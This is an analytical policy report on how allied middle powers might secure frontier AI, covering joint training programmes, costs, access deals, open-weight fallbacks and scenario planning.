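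Leicht (2026) explains in *The Moonshot* that the famous figures of a few million dollars for Chinese models are also misleading, because they cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for the experiments before that run, for the coding agents its researchers use, and for the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025. Some of the savings may also depend on somebody else having reached the frontier first, because a follower can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and can see which abilities are possible. Leicht expects this to become harder if American developers stop selling their best models openly.

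Mistral is even weaker evidence. Leicht groups it with Cohere and Aleph Alpha, the main Canadian and German developers, as companies that have not come close to the frontier. Mistral also still needs hardware despite its efficiency. In 2026 it committed about $1.4 billion to data centres in Sweden, according to Observer's *Aidan Gomez’s Cohere Acquires Germany’s Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026).

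The memo rejects "fast-following", in which a developer stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost, as a strategy for bridge powers, on the grounds that it needs continual subsidy and leaves the whole economy with less efficient tools. Yet DeepSeek and Mistral are fast followers, and their record is fairly good evidence that allies could maintain a respectable model for emergencies. It doesn't show that a partnership could reach the frontier, because neither company has done so.

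### Leicht's $500 billion project

In June 2026, days after an American export control took Fable 5 off the market, Leicht tried to work out what a serious attempt at the frontier would require. He argues that if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies can't rely on the United States to share them, then allies need their own frontier model almost regardless of the price. Leicht has long doubted that conclusion, but he thinks the evidence for both premises is growing.

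He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely first members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would get a standing invitation, but he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they need American security guarantees. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate with the project. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members' own, without full voting rights. Washington would try to tempt members away with better bilateral deals, so each member would irrevocably commit most of its money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

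A new company would train the model. Leicht wants it to look like today's successful developers, with a small, powerful leadership chosen for its research judgement and ability to build large organisations. It would have offices in several cities, partly because researchers want to live in different places. It would buy teams and technology from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but discard their structures, because he thinks the best researchers regard them as failures.

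Each government would appoint a "czar", a politician or official of ministerial or similar rank with a team of AI policy experts. If the company wanted a cluster's whole electricity supply six months earlier, for example, the German czar would explain the request to the ministries in Berlin and tell the company if it conflicted with something the government could not give up. The czars would not take part in the technical work, because Leicht fears that officials would slow it down.

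His budget covers four years:

| Item | Cost (billion US dollars) | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Protection from higher energy bills, payments to people who lose out, money for host regions |
| Staff | 65 | Seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, including compensation for the shares they give up |
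| Rented and requisitioned compute | 25 | Capacity to start work before the new data centres open |
| Existing firms | 25 | The useful half of the allied AI sector |
| Grid and power generation | 10 | Grid improvements and some new power plants |
| Energy | 3 | Electricity for the data centres |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

The items add up to roughly the $500 billion Leicht gives as the total, though some are rougher than others. He allows $10 billion for the 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years at those rates would cost between $3 billion and $5 billion. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, $3 billion would power 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year. He warns that his numbers for chips and data centres could be wrong by a lot and claims only the right order of magnitude.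 Chips and data centres make up more than half the total, so errors in the smaller items hardly affect it.

He estimates the project's size by assuming it would need about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might need more capacity for research. It would pay more per chip because it would be an inexperienced builder entering a crowded market.

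Governments would carry most of the cost at first, through direct funding and guarantees for private investors. In return, the public would own the company, and governments could later sell part of it, so Leicht compares the money to a risky sovereign wealth fund. The budget averages $125 billion a year over four years. Abecassis and colleagues put the announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate at more than $100 billion a year, so this scale is not unusual for the industry, though it would be very unusual for a group of governments.

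Two of the smaller items depend on American goodwill. Coding agents now do much of the work inside an AI developer, and the project would have to rent them until it could make its own. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival frontier models. The project would also recruit people from American companies, partly for their knowledge of training methods, but those companies are dividing up that knowledge so that each employee sees less of it. A project that started in 2028 might therefore get less for its $65 billion than one that started in 2026.

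Leicht expects that, if all went well, the project would have a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres opened, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He thinks the frontier model would help for about three months. To stay at the frontier, the project would then have to pay for the next model on top of the $500 billion, without the revenue that American companies earn from their products. Leicht suggests that members might have to steer their own industries towards the shared model, and he expects them to keep subsidising it for the foreseeable future.

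Leicht says some readers will take all this as a plan and others as a demonstration that the idea leads to absurd results. He doesn't expect any cabinet to approve the money. He still prefers access deals, foreign investment and closer ties between allied industries and American developers, though he admits that these leave allies without full control of their fate.

### What if the programme falls short?

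Leicht argues that a project that misses the frontier is not worth having as a response to American unreliability. If Washington locks up the best models and those models decide economic and military contests, a cheaper project that produced a model a year behind would be of little use. If Washington leaves access open, allies could import the best model and save the money.

Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing". A partnership that fell short would still bring researchers home, assemble data and build infrastructure that members could use for other things. But Abecassis and colleagues also write that only frontier-level capabilities would reduce the dependence and weakness they describe. They agree with Leicht on that main point, and a country could buy the other benefits more cheaply in other ways.

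Leicht's dilemma leaves out the cases in between, such as Washington cutting off a model for three weeks, or letting hospitals use it but not ministries of defence. A country with a somewhat older model of its own could keep services running in the meantime. Leicht partly accepts this. He thinks fast followers weaken American leverage a little and suit companies that don't want to share sensitive data, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. His argument is therefore a good one against spending $100 billion on a joint programme meant to reach the frontier cheaply, but not against spending much less on a fallback.

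### Why one estimate is $6.6 billion and another $500 billion

The Blueprint forecasts that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Leicht's total is about 75 times as large, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that either is unrealistic.

Abecassis and colleagues start from the estimated cost of training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about $480 million, and assume that the cost of the leading run keeps growing 2.4 times a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024. Three years of growth give

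$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion.

This is an amortised cost, meaning it counts only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses. If a cluster lasts four years and a run occupies it for four months, about a twelfth of the purchase price counts towards the run's cost. The figure also includes electricity.

The memo separately forecasts the price of buying a leading cluster. It starts from $3 billion in 2025 and assumes growth of 1.9 times a year, reaching $20.6 billion in 2028. This is still much less than Leicht's $275–300 billion, because his estimate covers everything a developer runs over four years, including thousands of experiments, failed attempts, coding agents for the staff and several generations of models. The memo notes that leading developers may undertake several such runs and cluster builds a year, and that its numbers are not annual budgets.

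A further $170 billion of Leicht's total pays for staff, existing firms and political compensation, none of which is in the Blueprint's forecasts. The $80 billion for political compensation is the most debatable of these. A coalition with more public support might need much less, and one facing rising electricity bills might need more.

The Blueprint's forecasts may also be too low. It reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, whereas its own trend gives $1.15 billion for that year. For clusters, it cites a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, more than ten times its own. So $6.6 billion is a reasonable figure for a single run if past trends hold, but a finance minister should not treat it as the cost of being at the frontier.

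Neither estimate properly covers the cost of running the model at home. Abecassis and colleagues say their memo concentrates on training infrastructure, and Leicht's project would save money by serving few users in its early years. If Germany wanted the shared model in every hospital, school and factory, it would have to pay for a lot of inference capacity on top of its contribution to training. Part of that spending would replace what German users now pay American suppliers.

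### A joint programme led by Washington

The partners' dependence on American chips and companies would matter less if the United States were a member. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, designed such a programme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025. He calls it a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, such as France and the Netherlands. Leading AI companies, chip designers and cloud providers would take part as partners.

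Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. On that assumption, a frontier cluster in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, more than almost any company could provide. Allies could spread the debt over several national budgets. They could also contribute lithography machines, chip factories, researchers and electricity that the United States needs.

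He proposes starting with a pilot. The members would agree on funding and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it goes on sale, since companies would already have reserved the current one. They would then build a cluster, train one frontier model with careful testing throughout, and give members access to it. If that worked, they would buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model. They would decide every one or two years whether to continue. CERN similarly built each particle accelerator only after the previous one had succeeded. This approach is more cautious than Leicht's demand that members commit most of their resources at the start.

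Later, private and national developers could join the programme. Belfield would still let companies train frontier models on their own, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a fixed period. After a training run, the partnership could pass its chips on to companies and public bodies in member countries and buy newer ones. The members might also share some information about their training runs with rivals such as China to reassure them. Belfield recognises that reserving chips would be a major intervention in the market. It would also keep the newest hardware from the companies whose cooperation the programme needs.

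The partnership could train in one place or combine data centres in several countries into a "virtual" cluster. In the second, federated arrangement, each centre trains on its own chips and regularly exchanges updates with the others to produce one model. Existing public computers in Europe and the United States could contribute, and no member would have to send all its money to a single site.

Belfield nevertheless prefers a single location. He cites an experiment in which federated training of a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. More sites would also give spies more places to attack and make it harder for a rival government to check that the partnership wasn't conducting a secret training run. He would therefore put the main cluster in the United States, where its security services could protect it, perhaps near an international city so that foreign scientists could visit easily.

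Members could use the finished model by sending requests to a central service, which would keep the weights in one place. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and run it locally. Belfield compares the transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities.

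Whether allies hold the model's weights or only send requests to it matters more to them than almost anything else in the proposal. A country that only sends requests would be in much the same position as a customer today, except that it would have helped pay for the model. If Canada or Japan held the weights at home, it could keep running the current model after a quarrel with the United States, but it would still depend on a cluster there for the next model.

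Allies would also have little formal power. Belfield thinks voting would risk deadlock, or the United States being outvoted, which Washington would never accept. The US government would therefore make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections and leave. He compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies developed a combat aircraft. Partners' contributions affected their access to technology, subcontracts and aircraft, while the United States benefited most. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

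Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five (legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. He presents these rankings as his own judgements in an unsettled debate. The feasibility ranking looks right, because the American programmes described in the previous section offer allies products and places in supply chains but no role in training a model.

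If Washington refused, allies might threaten to build without it. Belfield sketches such a project, with chip machinery from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it second-best and useful mainly for bargaining, since several of these countries depend on the United States for their defence. Leicht's *Moonshot* is in effect a version of that fallback with cost estimates, and it leaves the countries Belfield worries about most on the waiting list.

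### What Canada and Europe have done

Canada and Germany have taken a step towards a shared developer through a corporate takeover rather than a treaty. In April 2026, Toronto-based Cohere announced that it would take over Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. The deal valued the combined company at about $20 billion and gave it headquarters in both countries, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, agreed to invest $600 million and host Cohere's systems in its cloud. The German government plans to be a major customer.

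The merger adds less to the effort to train large models than it appears to. Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build them in September 2024, when its founder argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* describes both companies as focused on specialised applications for businesses. It also relays a German report that Cohere's shareholders would get around 90 per cent of the combined company, so the deal is closer to a Canadian purchase than a merger of equals.

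On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, announced that his government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*). Bloomberg puts this at up to US$1.14 billion (cited in Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). The investment is part of a funding round that Cohere hopes will reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. At that valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company. Ottawa had earlier promised up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project for Cohere, and confirmed the promise in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025).

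Canada will pay in stages. In return, Global News reports, Cohere will stay headquartered and incorporated in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. Germany plans to pay a symbolic €1 for a stake that carries special rights to protect "digital sovereignty", and is considering a larger stake, according to NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

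Two allied governments will thus have some influence over Cohere, whose customers can already run its models on their own machines, including ones with no outside connection (Cohere, 2026). But the Canadian conditions that Global News lists concern jobs, research and investment. They don't require Cohere to reach the frontier, and they don't include a right to the weights of future models, which members of the Blueprint's partnership would expect. Cohere says it will spend part of the money on compute to train "frontier-level enterprise models", a more limited aim than matching the best general-purpose models.

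These amounts are small compared with what the leading developers spend. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. Canada's whole stake would cover less than a month of that rent. The full funding round, about US$5 billion, would pay for the leading training run that the Blueprint forecasts for 2027, at $2.8 billion, but not for the one in 2028. Cohere also has to pay for its staff, research and service to 300 customers. The round is 1 per cent of Leicht's budget.

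The day after Carney's announcement, Canada joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries buy and share supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Its network has 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories" that help researchers and companies develop models. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany, according to BetaKit. Canada is also building a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to adding it to the network. That would be close to the exchange of computing time that ECFR proposed.

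These machines are far below frontier scale. According to the Blueprint, JUPITER has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI. Leicht's project would need about 3 million newer ones, 125 times as many. At the exchange rate implied by the Cohere figures, the Canadian supercomputer programme is worth around 630 million US dollars, about a fifth of what the leading cluster of 2025 cost. EuroHPC also divides its machines among many users who apply for time, whereas a frontier developer needs a huge cluster to itself for months.

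The planned gigafactories would come closer. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that the EU now wants seven of them and hopes to raise €30 billion, largely from private investors. If each had 100,000 chips, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the number in Leicht's budget, and those chips would be spread over several sites and shared with other users. The Blueprint's plan relied on five gigafactories delivering chips by 2027. That date is unlikely given the construction times in the Carnegie paper, because companies had until 12 November 2026 to apply to build them.

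Leicht called shared computing capacity one of the most obvious ways for middle powers to cooperate in the short term, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. He added that it does not yet reduce their dependence on the United States, where companies are building clusters that each draw a gigawatt.

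## Third view: do not rely on a fixed split

A country that signs an access deal risks American companies no longer selling to it, and one that puts most of its AI money into a joint programme risks the programme never reaching the frontier. Some authors would avoid both risks but disagree about how. They propose competing on the use of AI, buying from several suppliers, relying on free or slightly older models, or choosing only policies that make sense in several different futures.

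### Compete on using AI

For most work, a country may gain more from using a good model widely than from having the best one. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern argue this in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary that RUSI, a London defence think tank, published in February 2026. They accept that some military systems need the fastest model available. But they think a model near the frontier is enough for manufacturing, healthcare and shipping if firms properly build it into their work. A shipyard that reorganises its scheduling around last year's model will probably do better than one that buys this year's model and barely uses it.

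They propose a partnership between Britain and Canada, which other allies could join later. The two countries would jointly fund ready-to-use defence AI, try it out in shared exercises, and exchange specialist staff. They would also buy together and adopt common standards, so that a small company could win approval once and sell in both markets. Canada would draw on the testing expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, so the plan does include a little specialisation.

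In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) also advise most countries to concentrate on adoption, but they care more about which model a country adopts. Their first recommendation is to secure access to frontier models and compute. The other six are to spread AI through the economy, combine national demand, avoid lock-in, build small models for local needs, train people and plan energy supply. In the foreword, Tony Blair calls the failure to get and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

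The RUSI commentary doesn't discuss where the near-frontier models would come from, and four months after its publication that question became pressing. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

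The country that had followed the deployment advice most thoroughly would have had the most to lose from a suspension. For example, a hospital that plans its operations with an American model would be disrupted more than one that still plans them on paper.

Song and colleagues offer two partial answers. They expect suppliers to favour countries with strong, coordinated demand, which should help when companies are rationing chips. Such demand would help less against an order from Washington, since the June order went ahead even though it made Anthropic lose its American customers too. They also want some computing capacity at home for critical services, though they think governments often overstate how much they need. Forethought has suggested that middle powers help the United States compete with China and secure continued access in return, though it admits that securing access is hard.

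Wide adoption is worth pursuing under any of these arrangements. Middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, as another paper from the Foundation for American Innovation points out, and they needn't exhaust themselves in a race they can't win. But they must still decide whose models to adopt and what to do if those models become unavailable.

### Several suppliers and a minimum at home

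Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty". A group of middle powers would keep its own capability in some parts of the AI industry, such as industrial data and applications, and accept dependence in others, such as advanced chips. Members would pool whatever needs scale, possibly including large training runs, but each would control how it used the results. They could still work with American and Chinese firms. The aim is to prevent any single supplier or government from stopping their most important systems.

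Brookings sees the best opening in AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less established. China is already strong there and accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore advises concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where the buyer cares which country's law governs the supplier, rather than competing on price. For example, a port authority might refuse a Chinese control system for its cranes, however cheap.

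Governments could create this market with their own purchases. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with the €10 billion of public money on offer for the gigafactories. If they committed part of that spending in advance, companies could borrow against the expected income and build before private customers arrived.

Japan's Noetra project shows the appeal and limits of the idea. It has 44 investors, and its researchers are using Japanese manufacturing expertise to develop models for robotics and industry. But it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still obstruct it. Brookings suggests joint stockpiles of chips, support for factories run by Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and open-weight models as a fallback, but concedes that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute.

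The full plan would also be expensive. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says the likeliest European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The total is not far from the $500 billion for Leicht's joint frontier project, so the plan is not a modest alternative for a country that finds Leicht's project unaffordable.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a cheaper version, which it calls hedging. A country combines products from several foreign suppliers and builds its own only where independence is essential. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services but funds Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries like Japan and Singapore, which can pay for the extra staff and complexity and face no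 immediate threat to their survival. It also warns that the United States, China and Europe may each become suspicious of a country that buys from all three.

Washington shows early signs of such suspicion. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that members of Pax Silica can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings worries that the wording could cover a project involving only allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is weak evidence of American policy.

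Buying from several American companies helps with price rises and technical failures, but it gives less protection against restrictions by the US government. In June 2026 Washington restricted both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models, so a customer of both companies would have had trouble with both at once.

None of these authors expects a country to replace everything it imports. Combining the proposals of Chatham House, Brookings and Song and colleagues gives a fairly concrete minimum:

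- staff who can test, run and monitor foreign AI systems;
- computing capacity at home for defence, essential infrastructure, healthcare and core public administration, with some spare chips;
- a recent open-weight model, which staff have already adapted and tested on that hardware;
- procurement rules that require software and data to work with more than one supplier;
- reserved money and contracts negotiated in advance with replacement suppliers.

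If an American supplier suspended its service, a hospital in such a country could switch to the open model within hours or days. The service would get worse but continue. Routine work wouldn't require expensive hardware. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Serving millions of users at once would cost far more, so the government would have to decide in advance which services come first.

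The testing staff also need access to the most powerful models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most decision-makers, except the few with such access, lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for the next cyber crisis. Without that access, even a country with excellent specialists may not know what its attackers will soon be able to do.

### Open models and fast followers

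The fallback depends on somebody continuing to release good open-weight models. The Austrian institute oiip is not very worried about this. It argues that frontier models are decisive in the race for dominance between the United States and China, but that other countries can get good enough AI without building them. It attributes this to a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models keep catching up with the leaders, at least for now.

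Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. The average lag in October 2025 was three months, or 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening, but the margin of error on a single model's score is several points, so the change may not mean much.

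The lag is longer on some tasks. In September 2026, Epoch found open models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, it put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Some of the difference could be spurious, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower an open model's scores. If the correction applied in full to Epoch's overall figure, the lag would be close to the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

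Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to comparing open and closed models by a single number, because it hides which abilities the open models have. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a later post in the same newsletter, Interconnects, predicts that open models won't keep up in every area. A government should therefore ask how well an open model does the jobs it is needed for. A model that trails closed models by four months on average may handle tax letters well but be a poor choice for defending a power grid.

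Being behind could hurt most in defence. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Any attacker can download that model, so a defender using it has no advantage, and one using an older model is in the position Leicht warned about.

Most of the best open models also come from Chinese companies. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on foreign closed ones, and notes that openness has helped national AI projects learn from each other. But it warns that open models can still leave a country dependent. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a country has already downloaded, but Moonshot or Z.ai could stop releasing new models, and the old copy would slowly become obsolete.

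Allies could guard against this by funding their own fast follower. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said people use the term for two things. One is a developer that does all its own research but runs four months behind. It costs almost as much as a frontier developer and never has the best product to sell. The other is a developer that saves money by imitating frontier models, for example through distillation, so it depends on continuing to see those models.

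A fast follower has the same problem as a joint programme that misses the frontier. It is of little use if Washington withholds the best models, and unnecessary if they stay on sale. If the models were withheld, the follower also couldn't see what to copy. Leicht adds that the gap would grow, because frontier companies would use their best coding agents on their own research while followers worked with inferior ones.

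He doubts that Washington would tolerate a successful follower that released its models openly. Every dangerous capability developed in America would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later. American companies would have only four months to sell a model before a similar one became free.

As with the joint programme, the dilemma leaves out the cases in between, such as Anthropic's own releases. The company offered Mythos only to selected institutions and sold Fable, a more limited version, to the public. A follower could study Fable and learn most of what ordinary public services such as hospitals and tax offices need, but it would learn little about the cyber abilities Anthropic had held back, so it would be weak in national defence.

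Even so, these intermediate cases are a stronger reason to keep a copy of an open model than to pay for a new one. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are available at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. An allied follower would be worth funding mainly if Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, or if regulators refused to allow Chinese models in sensitive systems. Both are plausible, but a treasury should ask how likely they are before it pays for a follower.

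### Plan for more than one future

All these proposals depend on guesses about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and his co-authors focus on two uncertainties: how fast the frontier advances, and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Combining the two gives four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

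In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of compute bring fast, dramatic progress, and one company or a small group gains a large lead with systems that others can't easily copy. The leading companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their research secret, while export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. As the models become more useful for cyberattacks and war, security agencies press for tighter limits on who gets them. Allied governments might negotiate some access, but the public would get very little. The best protection for some middle powers would be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

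If either variable changes, a different strategy looks best. If progress is fast but cheap models stay close behind, access matters less than how quickly firms and public offices can reorganise, and the advice in the RUSI commentary is sound. If progress is slow and the gap is large, an expensive joint model becomes more attractive because it would stay useful for longer than the three months Leicht now expects. If progress is slow and the gap is small, there is little reason to pay for a joint model.

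As Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge, the two variables are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute may also favour whoever has the most compute. A lag measured in months can mislead, because if the frontier advances twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind is missing twice as much progress.

They think leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and protect themselves against the worst outcomes. But they don't recommend waiting for certainty. Taiwan, for example, would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

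Taiwan's example also shows that such a position takes a long time to build. Chatham House considers it an open question which companies will be the TSMC and ASML of the 2030s. The advice is therefore easier to follow for the Netherlands or South Korea than for a country that has to guess where the next chokepoint will be.

Analysts also disagree about how to use a chokepoint. Brookings says middle powers shouldn't use their chip machinery and memory to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht thinks chokepoints are of limited use in normal conditions, but more promising when a whole coalition uses them to defend something modest, such as the continued sale of American chips, and when Nvidia, which needs the same supplies, has a reason to lobby for the coalition.

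The minimum capability described above works at least as well across the scenarios. In Chokepoint World it would keep essential services running, and if the gap stayed small it would provide AI close to the best available. It also costs much less than most of the alternatives, and a country can start on it without anyone else's agreement.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views want allied countries to have good AI that they can depend on. They disagree about the answers to five questions:

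1. Does specialisation save money? Supporters of a joint programme want to split one training bill. Those who prefer several suppliers accept some duplication as the price of safety.
2. Can one country train a model and another run it without losing much? Access deals assume so, and a joint programme with several training sites would have to divide training itself.
3. Can allied countries protect the weights? A country with its own copy is more independent, but each additional copy gives thieves another target.
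4. Will partners keep their promises when keeping them becomes costly? Leicht would rely on contracts and electricity supplies, the joint programme on shared ownership, and the hedgers on having somewhere else to go.
5. Can one country check safety for the others? Its testers would need early access to models trained abroad, and somebody would need the power to act on what they found.

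## Does specialisation save money?

Dividing AI work could save allied countries money in two ways. First, training has a fixed cost, so several countries can pay it once and all use the result. This argument would hold even if every country were identical. The second argument, which economists call comparative advantage, depends on countries being good at different things. Each might then get more from its power and chips by concentrating on its strengths.

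### One bill for training

Joint training saves a smaller share of total spending when more people use the model. As an invented example, suppose three countries each want a model that costs $6 billion to train, and each expects to spend $3 billion on running it. They would spend $27 billion in total if they trained separately and $15 billion, or 44 per cent less, if they trained one model together.

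If use grows tenfold, the total would be $108 billion with separate training and $96 billion with joint training. The countries would still save $12 billion, but that is only 11 per cent of the $108 billion. A government that plans to put AI in every school and factory should therefore worry more about the price of inference.

Abecassis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data. Most training text is public, but the most expensive material comes from specialists who label and annotate examples. American companies each pay for this material privately, but partners could pay for it once and share it.

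They also think that high training costs and low serving costs tend to produce a natural monopoly, because the developer with the most customers can spread its training costs over more of them and undercut everyone else. The strength of this effect depends on how cheap serving is. Leicht argues that every answer uses scarce chips. If so, the largest developer has less room to cut its prices. Several companies also still compete at the frontier.

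The fixed-cost argument doesn't settle who should do the training. OpenAI already spreads its training costs over customers in many countries, so a German firm with a subscription helps pay them without any treaty.

### Different strengths

Comparative advantage can make specialisation worthwhile even when one country is better at everything. In another invented example, countries A and B each have two gigawatts of data centres. Country A gets 100 units of training or 60 of inference from each gigawatt, while country B gets 20 units of training or 50 of inference.

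If both use one gigawatt for each task, together they produce 120 units of training and 110 of inference. Suppose B now switches entirely to inference and produces 100 units. A can supply the other 10 with a sixth of a gigawatt, which leaves it about 1.83 gigawatts for training:

1.83 × 100 ≈ 183 units of training.

The countries have as much inference as before and about 50 per cent more training, without building anything.

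A is five times as good as B at training but only slightly better at inference. For each unit of inference, A gives up 1.67 units of training, while B gives up only 0.4. The whole gain from specialising comes from this difference. If B could get 83 units of training from a gigawatt, it would give up as much training as A for each unit of inference, and there would be no gain.

The two countries still have to agree on how much training B gets in return for inference. B had 20 units of training before the deal, so if it now supplies A with 50 units of inference, it loses out unless it gets the benefit of at least 20 units of training in return. A could provide the benefit of up to 83 units and be no worse off than before. B will probably do badly in this negotiation if A can choose among several hosts, or if B has already closed its own laboratories.

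Defence economists have proposed a similar division among armed forces. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense* (2013), suggests that Britain and France could provide NATO's aircraft carriers while other European allies provide the escort ships, or that Germany could provide tanks and Turkey infantry. He doubts that governments would accept this. Countries don't trade army units in a market, so NATO's headquarters would have to assign the roles, and he thinks no nation would leave its security to an unelected international body.

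Hosting data centres is easier to divide, because cloud companies already compare sites around the world, so nobody has to assign hosting to a country such as Finland. Hartley's objection applies more to training, which a government might have to give up and hope that an ally shares the results.

The invented example also assumes that each country has a fixed two gigawatts of data centre capacity, but a company can ship its chips wherever they earn the most. If Texas were better at both tasks, the company would put everything there until it ran short of power, land or public support. Grid connections and building permits can't move, so the savings from specialisation depend largely on how much these local conditions matter.

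### What a good location is worth

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy model the finances of the same 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in each of ten countries. For each country they estimate construction and electricity costs, taxes and the time until the site opens. They then add up twelve years of revenue minus costs, plus a final value of eight times the site's average annual earnings.

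They discount future money at about 6 per cent a year. They also average two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas generators until then.

An American site comes out worth roughly $10 billion. The table gives their estimates of what different setbacks would cost it.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value (million US dollars) |
|---|---|
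| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State removes its tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

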